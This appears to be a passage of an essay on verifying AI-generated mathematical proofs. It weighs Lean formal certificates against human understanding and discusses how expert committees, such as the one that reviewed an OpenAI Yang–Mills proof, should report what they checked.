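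The article quotes Dongryul Kim, a researcher in London whose work would become simpler if the theorem is true. Kim is glad that someone has solved the problem but does not know whether anyone understands the proof yet. This is more informative than a general complaint about AI mathematics because Kim has a practical reason to want a usable proof. However, Kim assumes that the problem has been solved, which the evidence does not yet justify. For now, mathematicians can use the theorem if they state their results as conditional on it.

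A certificate would help mathematicians confirm a proof but would help them less in understanding it. Yuen, whose problem was among the ten in August, presumed that the proof was correct because of the Lean version but still expected to need time to digest it. In other cases, specialists can read an argument but can't be sure it is correct. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof had some problems at first and grew to more than 500 pages. It was formally verified only in November 2026.

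OpenAI's October proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory went through a more organized review. A committee of five outside experts, which Quanta Magazine calls a "shepherd's group" of eminent physicists, accepted it in November. Their report is *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Lean cannot detect such an omission, because a proof that takes its main idea from an uncited paper passes the kernel's check as easily as an original one. The check also does not measure the theorem's importance.

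Experts can also decide whether a formal statement matches the question people wanted answered. This takes judgement for Yang–Mills, because physicists used quantum field theory for decades without an agreed mathematical definition of it. The definitions in the Hodge conjecture are well established, so a committee could spend most of its time on the argument. It could ask where the new cycles come from, whether the method might work on varieties without complex multiplication, and how much of the proof is due to André, Deligne, Markman and others.

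A committee's approval is stronger evidence if its members publish a report explaining what they checked. Five people who each read the whole proof provide much stronger evidence than five who read only the introduction and trusted the certificate. It also matters who chose the members, particularly if the company that wants the result confirmed was involved. For a Millennium Prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, which is more than any committee can provide in a month.
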